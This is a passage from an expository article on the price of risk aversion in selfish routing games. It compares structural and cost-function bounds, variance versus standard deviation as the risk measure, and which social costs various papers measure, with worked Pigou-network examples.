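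Series-parallel networks have η = 1, Braess's network has η = 2, and any network with n nodes has η at most (n − 1)/2, rounded up. *Asymptotically Tight Bounds for Inefficiency in Risk-Averse Selfish Routing* (Lianeas, Nikolova and Stier-Moses) shows that the resulting bound is exact when n is a power of 2. *The Impact of Worst-Case Deviations in Non-Atomic Network Routing Games* (Kleer and Schäfer, 2016) extends this to every n and shows that the ratio can grow exponentially with n when there are several origins and destinations.

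A second kind of bound depends on the cost functions instead of the network. Meir and Parkes proved a bound of (1 + γκ)/(1 − μ), as did Lianeas and colleagues, where μ is the smoothness parameter for continuous traffic with λ = 1. On any network with affine mean delays, the bound is (4/3)(1 + γκ). It applies to the ratio to the optimum, and therefore also to the price of risk aversion, because a risk-neutral equilibrium never costs less than the optimum.

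Which bound is tighter depends on the network and the delay functions. With γκ = 1/4, the structural bound is 1.5 for Braess's network but can be as high as 13.5 for a network with 100 nodes, while the bound for affine delays is 1.67 for both. If delays can rise arbitrarily steeply, only the structural bound is finite.

Variance is measured in squared units of time, so the standard deviation would be a more natural measure of risk. But the standard deviations of a route's edges do not sum to the standard deviation of the route, so the argument with alternating paths fails. Lianeas and colleagues proved the structural bound for the standard deviation only for networks with η at most 2.

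### Which cost the ratios measure

All these works let perceived costs determine the equilibrium but compute the social cost from actual or expected delays.

| Work | Travellers minimise | Social cost | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angelidakis and colleagues | Delay at a given confidence level | Expected total delay | Ordinary planner's optimum |
| Meir and Parkes | Worst-case cost or regret | Total delay at the actual loads | Optimum |
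| Nikolova and Stier-Moses | Mean plus γ times variance | Expected total delay | Risk-neutral equilibrium |

Nikolova and Stier-Moses argue that a planner cares about long-run averages, such as total delay or emissions. But if travellers suffer from unpredictability itself, rather than just misjudging their delays, expected delay leaves out part of their cost.

The result can depend on which costs we add up. In the example of Angelidakis and colleagues, the ratio is 12.9, but the equilibrium would be optimal if we added up perceived costs instead.

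The numerator and denominator must also use the same cost. When worst-case planners with r = 2 use Pigou's network, their total delay is 3/4, which is optimal, but their perceived costs add up to 1. Dividing 1 by the optimal delay of 3/4 would give 4/3 and falsely indicate a loss. Dividing it by 7/8, the lowest possible total perceived cost, would give 8/7.

The price of risk aversion also uses true delays, but it compares the risk-averse equilibrium with the risk-neutral equilibrium rather than with the optimum. For a single game, multiplying this ratio by the PoA of the risk-neutral game gives the ratio to the optimum. In the Pigou network where risk aversion helps, this is (3/4) × (4/3) = 1.
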